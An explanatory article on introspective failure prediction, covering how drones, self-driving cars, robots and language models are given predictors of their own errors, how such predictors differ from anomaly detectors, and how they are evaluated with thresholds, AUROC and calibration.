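# Introspective failure prediction: machines that anticipate their own errors

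## What does it mean for a machine to predict its own failures?

Introspective failure prediction means giving a machine a way to forecast its own errors. Engineers have built such forecasts into drones, self-driving cars, robot arms and language models because these systems often give no sign when they make a mistake. The forecast may draw on the machine's internal computations, a record of its past mistakes, or a report the machine gives about itself.

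One example is a drone at Carnegie Mellon University that flew through dense forest, using software that estimated the distance to the trees from one forward-facing camera. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) added a separate model that scored each of the same images from 0 to 1, where a high score meant that the distance estimate was likely to be poor. Over-exposed images, for example, scored high. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and made short movements without turning until the images improved. To train the model, the researchers recorded how often the distance software correctly classified possible flight paths as clear or blocked, treating measurements from a stereo camera pair as the truth.

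A system fails when its output or action is wrong for its task, whether or not the input was unusual. A failure predictor is a component that estimates how likely a system is to fail on a given case. The prediction is introspective when the system, or a part attached to it, forecasts the system's errors from its state, failure record or self-report. The drone meets this definition only through its failure record, because the added model could not access the internal state of the depth software.

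Being able to predict when the depth software will fail does not necessarily make it possible to improve the software. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who had tried a similar method on ordinary photographs in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), gave several reasons. Some vision systems do not learn from data, so there is no training to improve. When the output is large, such as a label for every pixel, knowing that it is wrong does little to identify the right one. The signs of failure may also be hard for the system to use. For example, a failure may be predictable from the overall look of a photograph when the system works only on small patches of it. The argument is weaker for a yes-or-no classifier, because a confident prediction of error would reveal the correct answer. Even then, a predictor can identify pictures on which no answer should be trusted, such as a black-and-white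 photograph given to a classifier for the colour red.

### Two questions behind one word

Researchers apply the word "introspective" to methods that have little in common. It helps to distinguish them by what they predict and what inputs they use.

Some methods predict the errors of one particular system. Others flag cases that differ from what is normal, usually from the system's training data. These methods can disagree, because a system can fail on familiar cases and succeed on unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect inputs that are familiar but difficult. For example, a photograph crowded with small objects is ordinary, but software that divides pictures into objects may still fail on it. A robot can also complete its task in a scene unlike anything in its training, as Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL*.

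A method for predicting failures can use the raw sensor data, the system's intermediate results, its final output, or some mixture of these, according to *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a review of self-driving cars by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman. If the system can communicate, a method can also use its self-report, which is a description, in words or numbers, of its own state or chance of success.

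A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Together, the activations make up the network's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the network is about to make an error. A confidence score is part of the output. It is the number a network attaches to its answer, as when an object detector marks a shape as a pedestrian with a score of 0.93.

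*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal inputs. If an autoencoder rebuilds an input badly, the input is probably unfamiliar. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a small network on the activations of an object detector for cars to predict whether the detector had missed at least one object in the frame. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) also uses activations, but compares them with stored patterns of which neurons were on or off when the network classified training examples correctly. The monitor raises an alarm if a new pattern is too far from all the stored ones.

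Among the methods that read outputs, *ActProbe* (2026) forecasts a robot's failures using only the movements its control model commands. Seligmann and colleagues check whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. The robot plans a stretch of movement, carries out the beginning and plans again, and the overlapping parts of the two plans should roughly agree. Their full method also checks for unusual activations. For self-reports, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) had a robot report its expected performance to its operator before a navigation task. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether a language model could report that researchers had altered its activations, an unusual state that need not be an error.

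| What the method reads | Forecasts this system's own errors | Flags unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Zhang and colleagues: image features that go with low accuracy | Autoencoder, as in Rabiee and Biswas: inputs it rebuilds badly |
| Internal state | Keser and Knoll: activations that go with missed objects | *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*: patterns absent from training |
| Output | *ActProbe*: commanded movements that precede task failure | Seligmann and colleagues: successive plans that disagree |
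| Self-report | *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment*: expected competence, stated beforehand | *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*: reports of altered activations |

Some of the best-known work called "introspective" belongs in the top row and uses no information from inside the system whose failures it predicts. The drone is one case. Rabiee and Biswas say that such a predictor needs no information about the workings of the software it watches. Another is a warning system for self-driving cars that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) tested with BMW. "We completely ignore what the car thinks," its lead researcher, Eckehard Steinbach, said in TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* (2021). Yet the paper on the system, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*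 by Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), describes it as one that "learns introspectively from its own previous mistakes".

The predictor is called introspective because its training labels were moments when the car's own driving software disengaged or a human driver took over. Different driving software in the same car on the same roads would produce different labels, and therefore a different predictor, while a detector of unusual road scenes would not change.

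Research on language models uses a much stricter sense of introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it is accurate, would change if the state changed, is not simply inferred from the model's earlier output, and follows some internal recognition of the state. By that standard, neither the drone nor the car introspects, and adding a probe does not make a network introspective, because the prediction comes from the probe.

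"Introspection" is used loosely in other ways too. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) fed a summary of a network's activations back into a robot's controller to help it learn a task faster, but did not predict failures. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* describes robotic introspection as work mostly on atypical inputs and modes of operation, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table.

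The terms "self-monitor" and "external monitor" avoid some of the confusion. A self-monitor is a failure predictor that uses the system's own internal state or self-report. An external monitor is a separate component that predicts failures from the system's inputs, outputs or behaviour. The drone's predictor is an external monitor with introspective training labels. Its success is evidence that a system's errors are predictable, but it has no bearing on the separate questions of whether the internal state helps to predict them and whether the system itself knows about them.

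### Before, during and after

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes self-assessment before, during and after a task. Assessment beforehand predicts performance, assessment during the task lets the robot adapt, and assessment afterwards informs later behaviour.

An estimate made before a task starts gives people the most time to choose, for instance, between letting a robot navigate alone and steering it by hand. But the estimate can become outdated when conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose initial confidence is no longer valid once debris falls across its route.

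Monitoring during the task deals with this by repeating the estimate. *SAFE* (2025) does so for robots that run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. While the robot works, a detector reads the model's activations and computes a failure score. If the score passes a limit, the detector raises a flag, and the robot stops or a person takes over. The training data for SAFE record only whether each run succeeded or failed, not when things began to go wrong. A flag can therefore count as correct even if it comes after the failure, for example when the robot has already dropped a cup. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) addresses this by defining the problem so that detection must come no later than the failure. The interval between a warning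 and the failure it predicts is called the lead time.

Checking afterwards judges finished work, such as a language model's complete answer, but it can overlap with monitoring. For example, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) presents a mechanism that uses a model's internal signals to estimate whether its answer is correct. The mechanism also works on partial answers, early enough to stop the model before it finishes.

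Predicting a failure "before" it happens can mean before the software runs or before the machine acts on the output. The drone's predictor needs only the camera image, so it can reject a frame before the depth software runs. Keser and Knoll's method needs the detector's activations, and by the time these exist, the detector's output is largely determined. The method still counts as prediction in a useful sense, because the car has not yet acted on that output.

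### Measuring a predictor

Most failure predictors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers a warning. Suppose a predictor scores ten camera frames, and the system it monitors then fails on four of them.

| Frame | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
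| System | fails | fails | correct | fails | correct | correct | fails | correct | correct | correct |

With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor flags frames A, B, C and D. Frame C is a false alarm (a flagged correct case) and frame G is a miss (an unflagged failure). The miss rate is one in four failures, or 25%, and the false-alarm rate is one in six correct cases, or about 17%. A threshold of 0.2 would catch all four failures but would also raise three false alarms (C, E and F).

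Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) use standard decision theory to make such choices. They weight the loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. If a missed failure is four times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/(1+4), or 0.2. On the ten frames, the lower threshold then gives a total loss of 3 units, against 5 for the higher one. Grimmett and colleagues note that for a self-driving car, driving into an obstacle is far worse than stopping for nothing, but for an automatic emergency brake that assists a human driver, they rate the needless stop as the worse error.

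AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. A and B outrank all six successes, D outranks five and G outranks three, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

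A failure predictor can have a high AUROC and still miss many errors at the threshold in use. On one set of street images, Keser and Knoll's method reached an AUROC of 0.91 but missed 21% of the frames in which the detector had made an error. A simpler method that used only the last layer of the same detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.89, but missed 6%.

The scores may also be meaningful as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of all cases scored near 0.7 should turn out to be failures. In the example, the four highest scores average 0.78 and three of those four frames fail, while the six lowest average 0.23 and one of the six fails. The averages are close to the observed failure rates, but ten cases are far too few to establish calibration. Halving every score would leave the order of the frames unchanged, so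 the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the highest score would then be below 0.5, and a system with its threshold at 0.5 would never raise an alarm. The cost rule above would also break down, because it treats the score as a true probability.

Ranking and calibration must therefore be measured separately. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich's *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* reports both for its robots. It uses AUROC for ranking and expected calibration error for calibration. The latter groups cases by score and averages the gap between the stated and observed rates. For the ten frames in the two groups above, the error is about 0.05 with the original scores and 0.18 with the halved ones.

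### Where the idea comes from

Machines warned of their own breakdowns well before they ran neural networks. In 1992, IBM introduced "predictive failure analysis" for a hard disk drive. The drive measured a few mostly mechanical quantities, such as how high its heads floated above the disk, and compared them with fixed thresholds. It notified the computer if failure seemed likely soon, but the notification didn't include a degree of risk.

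According to Daftry and colleagues, the word "introspection" entered robotics with Aaron Morris's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007). Morris built robots for mines and tunnels, where hardware fails and the software's assumptions often turn out to be false. He argued that a robot in such places has to assess itself as well as its surroundings. His framework tracked the robot's own computational state, which is introspection in a fairly literal sense.

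Grimmett and colleagues applied the word "introspective" to classifiers in a 2013 paper on "knowing when we don't know", which their 2015 article extends. They called a classifier introspective if it is highly uncertain whenever it makes a mistake. They measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability lies on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly; a 90–10 split between two answers gives 0.47. They found that classifiers that average over many models compatible with the training data tended to do better than those that use a single best model. Far from the training data, the models' predictions differ, so averaging them lowers the classifier's confidence.

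The following year, Zhang and colleagues predicted failures from a vision system's input instead of its output. They argued that a predictor that uses only the image works with any vision system and can reject a bad image without running that system. Daftry and colleagues then applied this approach to the drone. They took their term from Morris, who had used it for monitoring a robot's computational state, and applied it to a model that uses only camera images. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), early definitions required only that a perception system predict when errors would occur, while later ones required a probability of error tied to the region of the sensor data on which the output depends.

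## How does predicting one's own errors differ from detecting anomalies?

Engineers can build failure predictors and anomaly detectors from the same parts, but a failure predictor's alarm is correct if the model goes on to make an error, while an anomaly detector's alarm is correct if the input is unusual. In machine learning, unusual inputs are usually out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different source than the training data.

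### Model scope and training distribution

The clearest statement of the contrast comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let f be a trained model, such as a network that labels photographs, and let Ω(x) be the true answer for an input x. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect failure predictor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside D_f, whereas a perfect anomaly detector raises one on exactly the inputs outside the in-distribution domain, D_ID. D_ID is the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data.

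The model scope D_f is defined in terms of the model f, so it changes with the model, and so does the perfect failure predictor. D_ID depends only on the task and the training data, so two networks trained on the same photographs share it even if one makes twice as many mistakes.

A perfect error predictor and a perfect anomaly detector agree when the model gets a familiar input right (no alarm) or a novel input wrong (alarm). They disagree in the other two cases. If a network mislabels a photograph that closely resembles its training data, the anomaly detector misses the error. If the network generalises well enough to recognise a cat in a photograph much brighter than any it learned from, the anomaly detector rejects the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues treat the missed errors as a threat to safety and the rejected answers as a loss of availability, meaning that the system can be used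 less often.

The one exception is an input that is novel because its true label is not among the model's options, such as a photograph of a frog given to a cat-or-dog classifier. The model cannot be right about such an input, so an anomaly detector that rejects it never rejects a correct answer. The detector can still miss errors on familiar inputs.

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images. It gets 2% of the 9,000 familiar ones wrong. The other 1,000 show fog, which was absent from the training data, and it gets 40% of those wrong.

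| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Novel images | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A perfect anomaly detector flags all 1,000 novel images. It catches 400 of the 580 errors (69%), misses the other 180, and raises 600 false alarms. Improving the detector would not help, because it already detects anomalies perfectly.

Now suppose engineers replace the classifier with a better one trained on the same data, which gets 1% of the familiar images and 10% of the novel ones wrong. Errors fall from 580 to 190. The anomaly detector flags the same 1,000 images as before, but only 100 of them are now errors, so it catches 53% of the errors and raises 900 false alarms. It predicts failures less well than before because the classifier now makes fewer mistakes in fog.

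D_ID is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is not obvious at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution (OOD). They also cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense. Strictly, then, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Checking whether an answer is right requires only the true label, although that can also become uncertain when a picture of a dog is too bright for the dog to be recognisable.

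### How many errors does a perfect anomaly detector catch?

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the difference matters on standard benchmarks. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained objects from classes the network had no label for. Another three contained the original test images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation. The last three contained adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes designed to make a network fail. They tested two network architectures on each of the 27 resulting datasets, for a total of 54 test scenarios.

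The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they simulated a perfect anomaly detector by flagging exactly those images. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it caught. For novel classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these scenarios. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

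A recall of 0.93 depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. A classifier might mislabel 7% of familiar images and, necessarily, every image from a novel class. If half of all the images are novel, a perfect anomaly detector catches about 93% of the errors. If only one image in ten is novel, it catches 61%, because errors on familiar images make up a larger share of the total. A machine that rarely encounters novel objects would get less protection from anomaly detection than these benchmarks suggest.

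Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors on how well they detected OOD images and how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain a network's activations on its training data and raises an alarm when new activations fall outside them. Its recall was clearly the highest for errors but did not stand out for OOD images. A developer who relied on the OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

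All six monitors learned only from the network's training data, with no examples of failures, so the experiment does not show that training on failures works better. Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD detection and model-scope detection are two ways to evaluate a monitor, and that the same monitor can be evaluated both ways.

Leaving out the training images that a network misclassifies can bring its monitor closer to the model scope. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor trained on all 50,000 learns those mistakes as examples of normal operation. Guérin and colleagues removed such images before drawing the boxes for a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision, the share of alarms that pointed to real errors, stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it required only checking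 which training images the network had got wrong.

### What can a monitor learn without failures?

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal operation, which most systems produce in abundance. A failure predictor usually needs recorded failures as well, and these are harder to get. For its tests on a real robot, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. A reliable system may not fail often enough to supply these examples. In simulation, *SAFE* left out one task, picking up a can of cola, because the robot succeeded 98% of the time.

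The SAFE researchers wanted failed runs because general-purpose robots often receive unfamiliar tasks, and they considered it too strict to treat every unfamiliar task as a failure. On simulated tasks that were new to the detector, SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. That alternative scored each moment by whether the robot's activations were closer to those from past successes or past failures. Because it also used failed runs, the comparison does not isolate the value of failure data.

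Normal examples can be used to limit false alarms but not misses. SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past runs to bound how often future runs will cross a threshold. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest score in each of many successful runs and set the threshold so that only 5% of those runs exceed it. If future successful runs resemble the recorded ones, about 5% of them will cause a false alarm. But engineers can't tell from successful runs how high the scores will be when the robot fails, so they can't bound the miss rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own robot monitor, Sentinel, which would need both successful and failed runs for a formal guarantee that it detects failures.

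*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for an idealised version of the problem. A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent but false statement. The proof represents the truth as a set K of correct statements and the model as the set G of statements it can produce, so the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

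The detector is not given K, only a list of candidate sets that includes it. It receives correct statements one at a time, and every correct statement eventually appears. It can also check whether any given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when one can work out which candidate is K from the same correct statements. In learning theory, this problem is called identification in the limit. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is solvable only if, roughly, each candidate contains a finite set of statements that serves as its fingerprint. Few collections of candidates meet this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that even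 the collection of all regular languages fails it. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

Suppose a model produces every statement on an endless list, and either all the statements are true or only finitely many are. An adversary begins by showing the detector statement 1 over and over. Statement 1 might be the only true one, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on forever. If all the statements are in fact true, the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed wrong infinitely many times. This can happen because correct examples can never contradict the possibility that a model produces all the true statements and some false ones too.

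Labelled errors remove this difficulty. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false. It then only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates at all, such a statement will eventually appear. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of candidates, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

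The theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is wrong, and it allows the detector unlimited time and computing power. It does not rule out that a detector trained only on correct examples could be right most of the time. For a drone or a robot arm, the theorem is therefore only an analogy, but it is useful because there, too, examples of success cannot show that a monitor accepts too much.

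### Failures that nobody has recorded

The main argument for anomaly detection is that a record of failures covers only the kinds that have already happened. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* with a simulated robot that had to place a square object on a peg. The robot sometimes let the object slip from its gripper, early or late in the run, sometimes left it tilted on the peg, and sometimes never picked it up. A predictor trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others, and collecting examples of them all may be impossible.

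Xu and colleagues trained their monitors only on successful runs. The best overall scoring method estimated how likely the current camera images and robot position would be in a successful run. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so a monitor that always or never raised an alarm would score 50%. The best methods averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use whichever method did best in each setting, so a single method chosen in advance would probably score somewhat lower.

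False alarms were the main weakness. In some trials on real robots, the researchers crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold, or gave it a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. They had set the alarm thresholds in familiar conditions, and in the new ones many methods flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that the robot's successes in these trials were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting the thresholds with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to record those runs before relying on the monitor there.

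Seligmann and colleagues also built their monitor without using failed runs. Some robot failures involve no visible anomaly, so the monitor raises an alarm when successive plans disagree as well as when activations are unusual. They scored each check by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which 1 is perfect. With one robot model, in a task with cups, the check on plans scored 0.97, the check on activations 0.78, and the two combined 0.93. In a task with a drawer, the scores were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. The combination was more dependable across the two tasks than either check alone, although the check on plans did better in the task with cups.

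Even a monitor trained without examples of failure needs an alarm threshold, and such examples help in setting it. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 image monitors against nine threats, such as blur, novel classes and adversarial attacks. The best thresholds came from combining familiar images with examples of the threat that the monitor would later face. Performance fell without those examples, even when a mixture of other threats was used instead. By one measure, adding that mixture was worse than using familiar images alone. An anomaly detector can therefore react to an unforeseen threat, but probably less well than in a test where researchers used that same threat to set the threshold.

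### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to aircraft that use a camera to find the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that draws a box around the runway in each image.

One monitor checked the operational design domain, the set of conditions the engineers designed the system for. It compared the aircraft's position and orientation with fixed limits, such as a maximum distance of three nautical miles and a maximum roll of ten degrees. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The model-scope monitor, like Outside-the-Box, drew boxes around the network's last-layer activations for correct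 detections and rejected detections whose activations fell outside them.

Guérin and colleagues classify a monitor as OOD or model-scope detection by its target. Dario and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. They classify monitors partly by their inputs, so a monitor that uses the network's activations or outputs counts as model-scope even if it has learned only from normal operation.

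The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen. Under their strict standard for placing the box, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
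| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The monitors caught similar numbers of errors but rejected very different numbers of images to do so. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of rejected images that the network got wrong. Rejecting images at random would give about 20%, the network's overall error rate. The operating-domain and OOD monitors barely improved on this, while the model-scope monitor nearly doubled it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to stop the system from running in conditions it was not designed for, whether or not the network is right.

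The three monitors mostly caught different errors. Together they caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

The OOD monitor was most useful when the researchers corrupted the images with brightness, blur, fog or noise. The operating-domain monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of the images. Dario and colleagues explain that the model-scope monitor depends on the network's processing, which the corruption also disturbs.

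The OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting every image. Under the lightest noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too. But with light frosted-glass blur, the two monitors caught almost the same number of errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in another sense. The researchers' network locates the four corners of the runway. They call an image out-of-model-scope if the network's activations lack the features that its answers normally rely on, such as runway edges and markings. To check for these features, they broke the activations down into 512 recurring patterns and trained a small classifier on which patterns were present in each image. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the patterns.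 The researchers discuss operating-domain and OOD monitors as complements to this check, but did not test them.

The classifier had to detect image crops from which the researchers had deliberately excluded all four corners of the runway, rather than ordinary mistakes by the network. The network could not give a correct answer for these crops, like the classifier that receives a photograph of a frog. The result shows that the network's activations reveal whether a runway is in view, but it does not show whether the monitor would catch a poor estimate of the corners when the runway is visible. Some test images did produce such estimates, which raised the mean error to 4.4 pixels, compared with a median of 1.9. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

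## How do drones and cars learn to foresee their own failures?

Researchers build most failure predictors for drones, cars and wheeled robots by letting the machine fail, keeping a record, and training a second model on that record. The best-known examples date from 2016 to 2022. Driving and depth-estimation software was much weaker then, so error rates from that period are a poor guide to current machines, but researchers still use the method.

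### The recipe

1. Run the system in realistic conditions and save the data that the predictor will later receive, such as camera images or the vehicle's speed.
2. Find the failures by comparing the system with something more reliable, such as a better sensor or a human driver.
3. Label the data. To judge single images, label each image by how badly the system did on it. To give advance warning, label the last few seconds before each failure as "failure" and other moments as "success".
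4. Train a second model to predict the labels from the saved data.
5. Choose the score above which the predictor gives a warning, and decide what the machine does then.

The more reliable sensor or driver is necessary only while collecting the data. Afterwards the predictor works alone.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied the recipe to a network that chose a car's speed and steering angle from front-camera video. They compared its choices with those of human drivers on Swiss roads, four times a second. Let A and S be the human's steering angle and speed at some moment, and A′ and S′ the network's. The network fails at that moment if

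|A − A′| ≥ T_a or |S − S′| ≥ T_s

where T_a and T_s are limits that the researchers set. A moment counts as hazardous if the network fails then or at any point in the next two seconds. If the network steers badly 12 seconds into a drive, every moment from the tenth second to the twelfth is hazardous, even if the network steered well until the end.

Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 video sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the failure predictor on another, and tested both on the third. A network makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so a predictor trained on those errors would predict too few failures.

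They found that the failures were predictable, but their definition of failure is debatable. The network never controlled the car, and its disagreement with a human driver is not always a mistake. For example, one good driver may slow down behind a cyclist where another overtakes.

### A drone in the forest

The Carnegie Mellon drone needed a different definition of failure, because its predictor judged depth software rather than driving. The drone's planner compared 78 possible paths, each five metres long. During data-collection flights, the drone carried the stereo pair, which measures distance from the offset between two lenses' views. Daftry and colleagues automatically labelled each image with the share of paths on which the single camera matched the stereo pair. If 62 of the 78 matched, the image scored 0.79.

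The failure predictor was a neural network with two streams. One processed single frames, which show problems such as over-exposure. The other processed optical flow, a map of how far each point moves between one frame and the next, which shows problems such as a sudden turn. Each stream had five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and two fully connected layers, which combine them. The network merged the streams into one list of features. A support vector machine, a simpler model that weights each feature, then converted the list into the failure score.

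The researchers collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept continuous stretches of flight together when splitting the images, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a random split would have tested the predictor on near copies of its training images.

When a score passed 0.5 in flight, the drone made a three-second emergency manoeuvre, moving only sideways, up or down. It avoided turning because a single moving camera measures distance by how much nearby objects shift relative to distant ones, and turning on the spot produces no such shift.

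To test the predictor without flying, Daftry and colleagues ranked images by predicted reliability, discarded the least reliable ones, and measured the depth software's average error on the rest. Their error-versus-failure-rate curve shows this average for every possible share of discarded images. That share is the "failure rate", which measures how often the system declines to answer rather than how often it is wrong.

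Suppose the software's errors on five images are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.2 metres, an average of 1.0. A perfect predictor would discard the image with the 3.2-metre error first, and the average would fall to 0.45. Discarding an image at random would usually leave the average near 1.0. A useful predictor therefore produces an error curve that falls steeply over the first few discarded images.

The depth software also estimated its own uncertainty as a variance for each pixel. Daftry and colleagues averaged this variance over the image and compared it with their predictor as a failure score. Their predictor did better, although it used only camera images. They repeated the comparison with other depth methods, including a regression method with larger errors. That method's own confidence ranked images little better than chance, while the image-based predictor still worked well.

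Daftry and colleagues explain that a confidence score captures only some kinds of error. For example, depth software can match the wrong tree trunks in two frames and compute a precise but false distance. The comparison was also uneven, because the predictor was trained on thousands of the software's errors and the variance-based confidence score was not. The result shows that training on failures can beat an untrained confidence score, but not that images contain more information about failure than the software's internal state. The researchers expected a combination of the two to work best.

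With the predictor, the drone flew an average of more than 1,000 metres before a pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. At 1.5 metres per second, that is about 11 minutes. The predictor helped more in dense forest than in open forest.

These flights tested the predictor and the manoeuvres together, so the distance does not show how much each contributed. The researchers had no stereo measurements during the flights and could not count false alarms. They had also designed the manoeuvres by hand for a few known problems, so the drone might correctly predict another kind of failure but respond with a manoeuvre that doesn't help. The drone flew on a light tether to comply with aviation rules, and the researchers say the tether did not affect how it flew.

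### Disengagements on German roads

Disengagements, triggered by either the car's safety system or the driver, are the most convenient record of failure for a complete self-driving car. Test cars need safety drivers anyway, so collecting these labels takes almost no extra work.

The Technical University of Munich and BMW used disengagements from six months of test drives around Munich. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) gives the fullest account of the data, which consisted of the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and 2,549 ten-second clips drawn at random from uneventful driving. Together the clips last about 14 hours. The summary of the 2020 paper by Kuhn and colleagues also gives this figure, which is easy to mistake for the total driving time.

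The researchers trained separate models for the vehicle's state and the camera images. The state model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Ten times a second, it received the vehicle's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turning. It worked best with three seconds of data at a time.

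For the camera model, the researchers subtracted images taken one second apart. Unchanging areas such as the sky mostly cancelled out, while a car cutting in remained visible. They combined three of these differences into one picture and gave it to an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. They retrained only its last layers, because a few thousand disengagements are not enough to train such a network from scratch.

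The combined predictor averages the probabilities from the camera model and the state model. The camera model can recognise a crowded junction several seconds ahead, while the state model reacts to braking or swerving just before the disengagement. Kuhn's thesis adds a model that uses the car's planned path, which may change several seconds before the car's movement does.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
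|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.85 |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.87 |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.92 |
| Camera and state | 88.2% | 0.95 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.96 |

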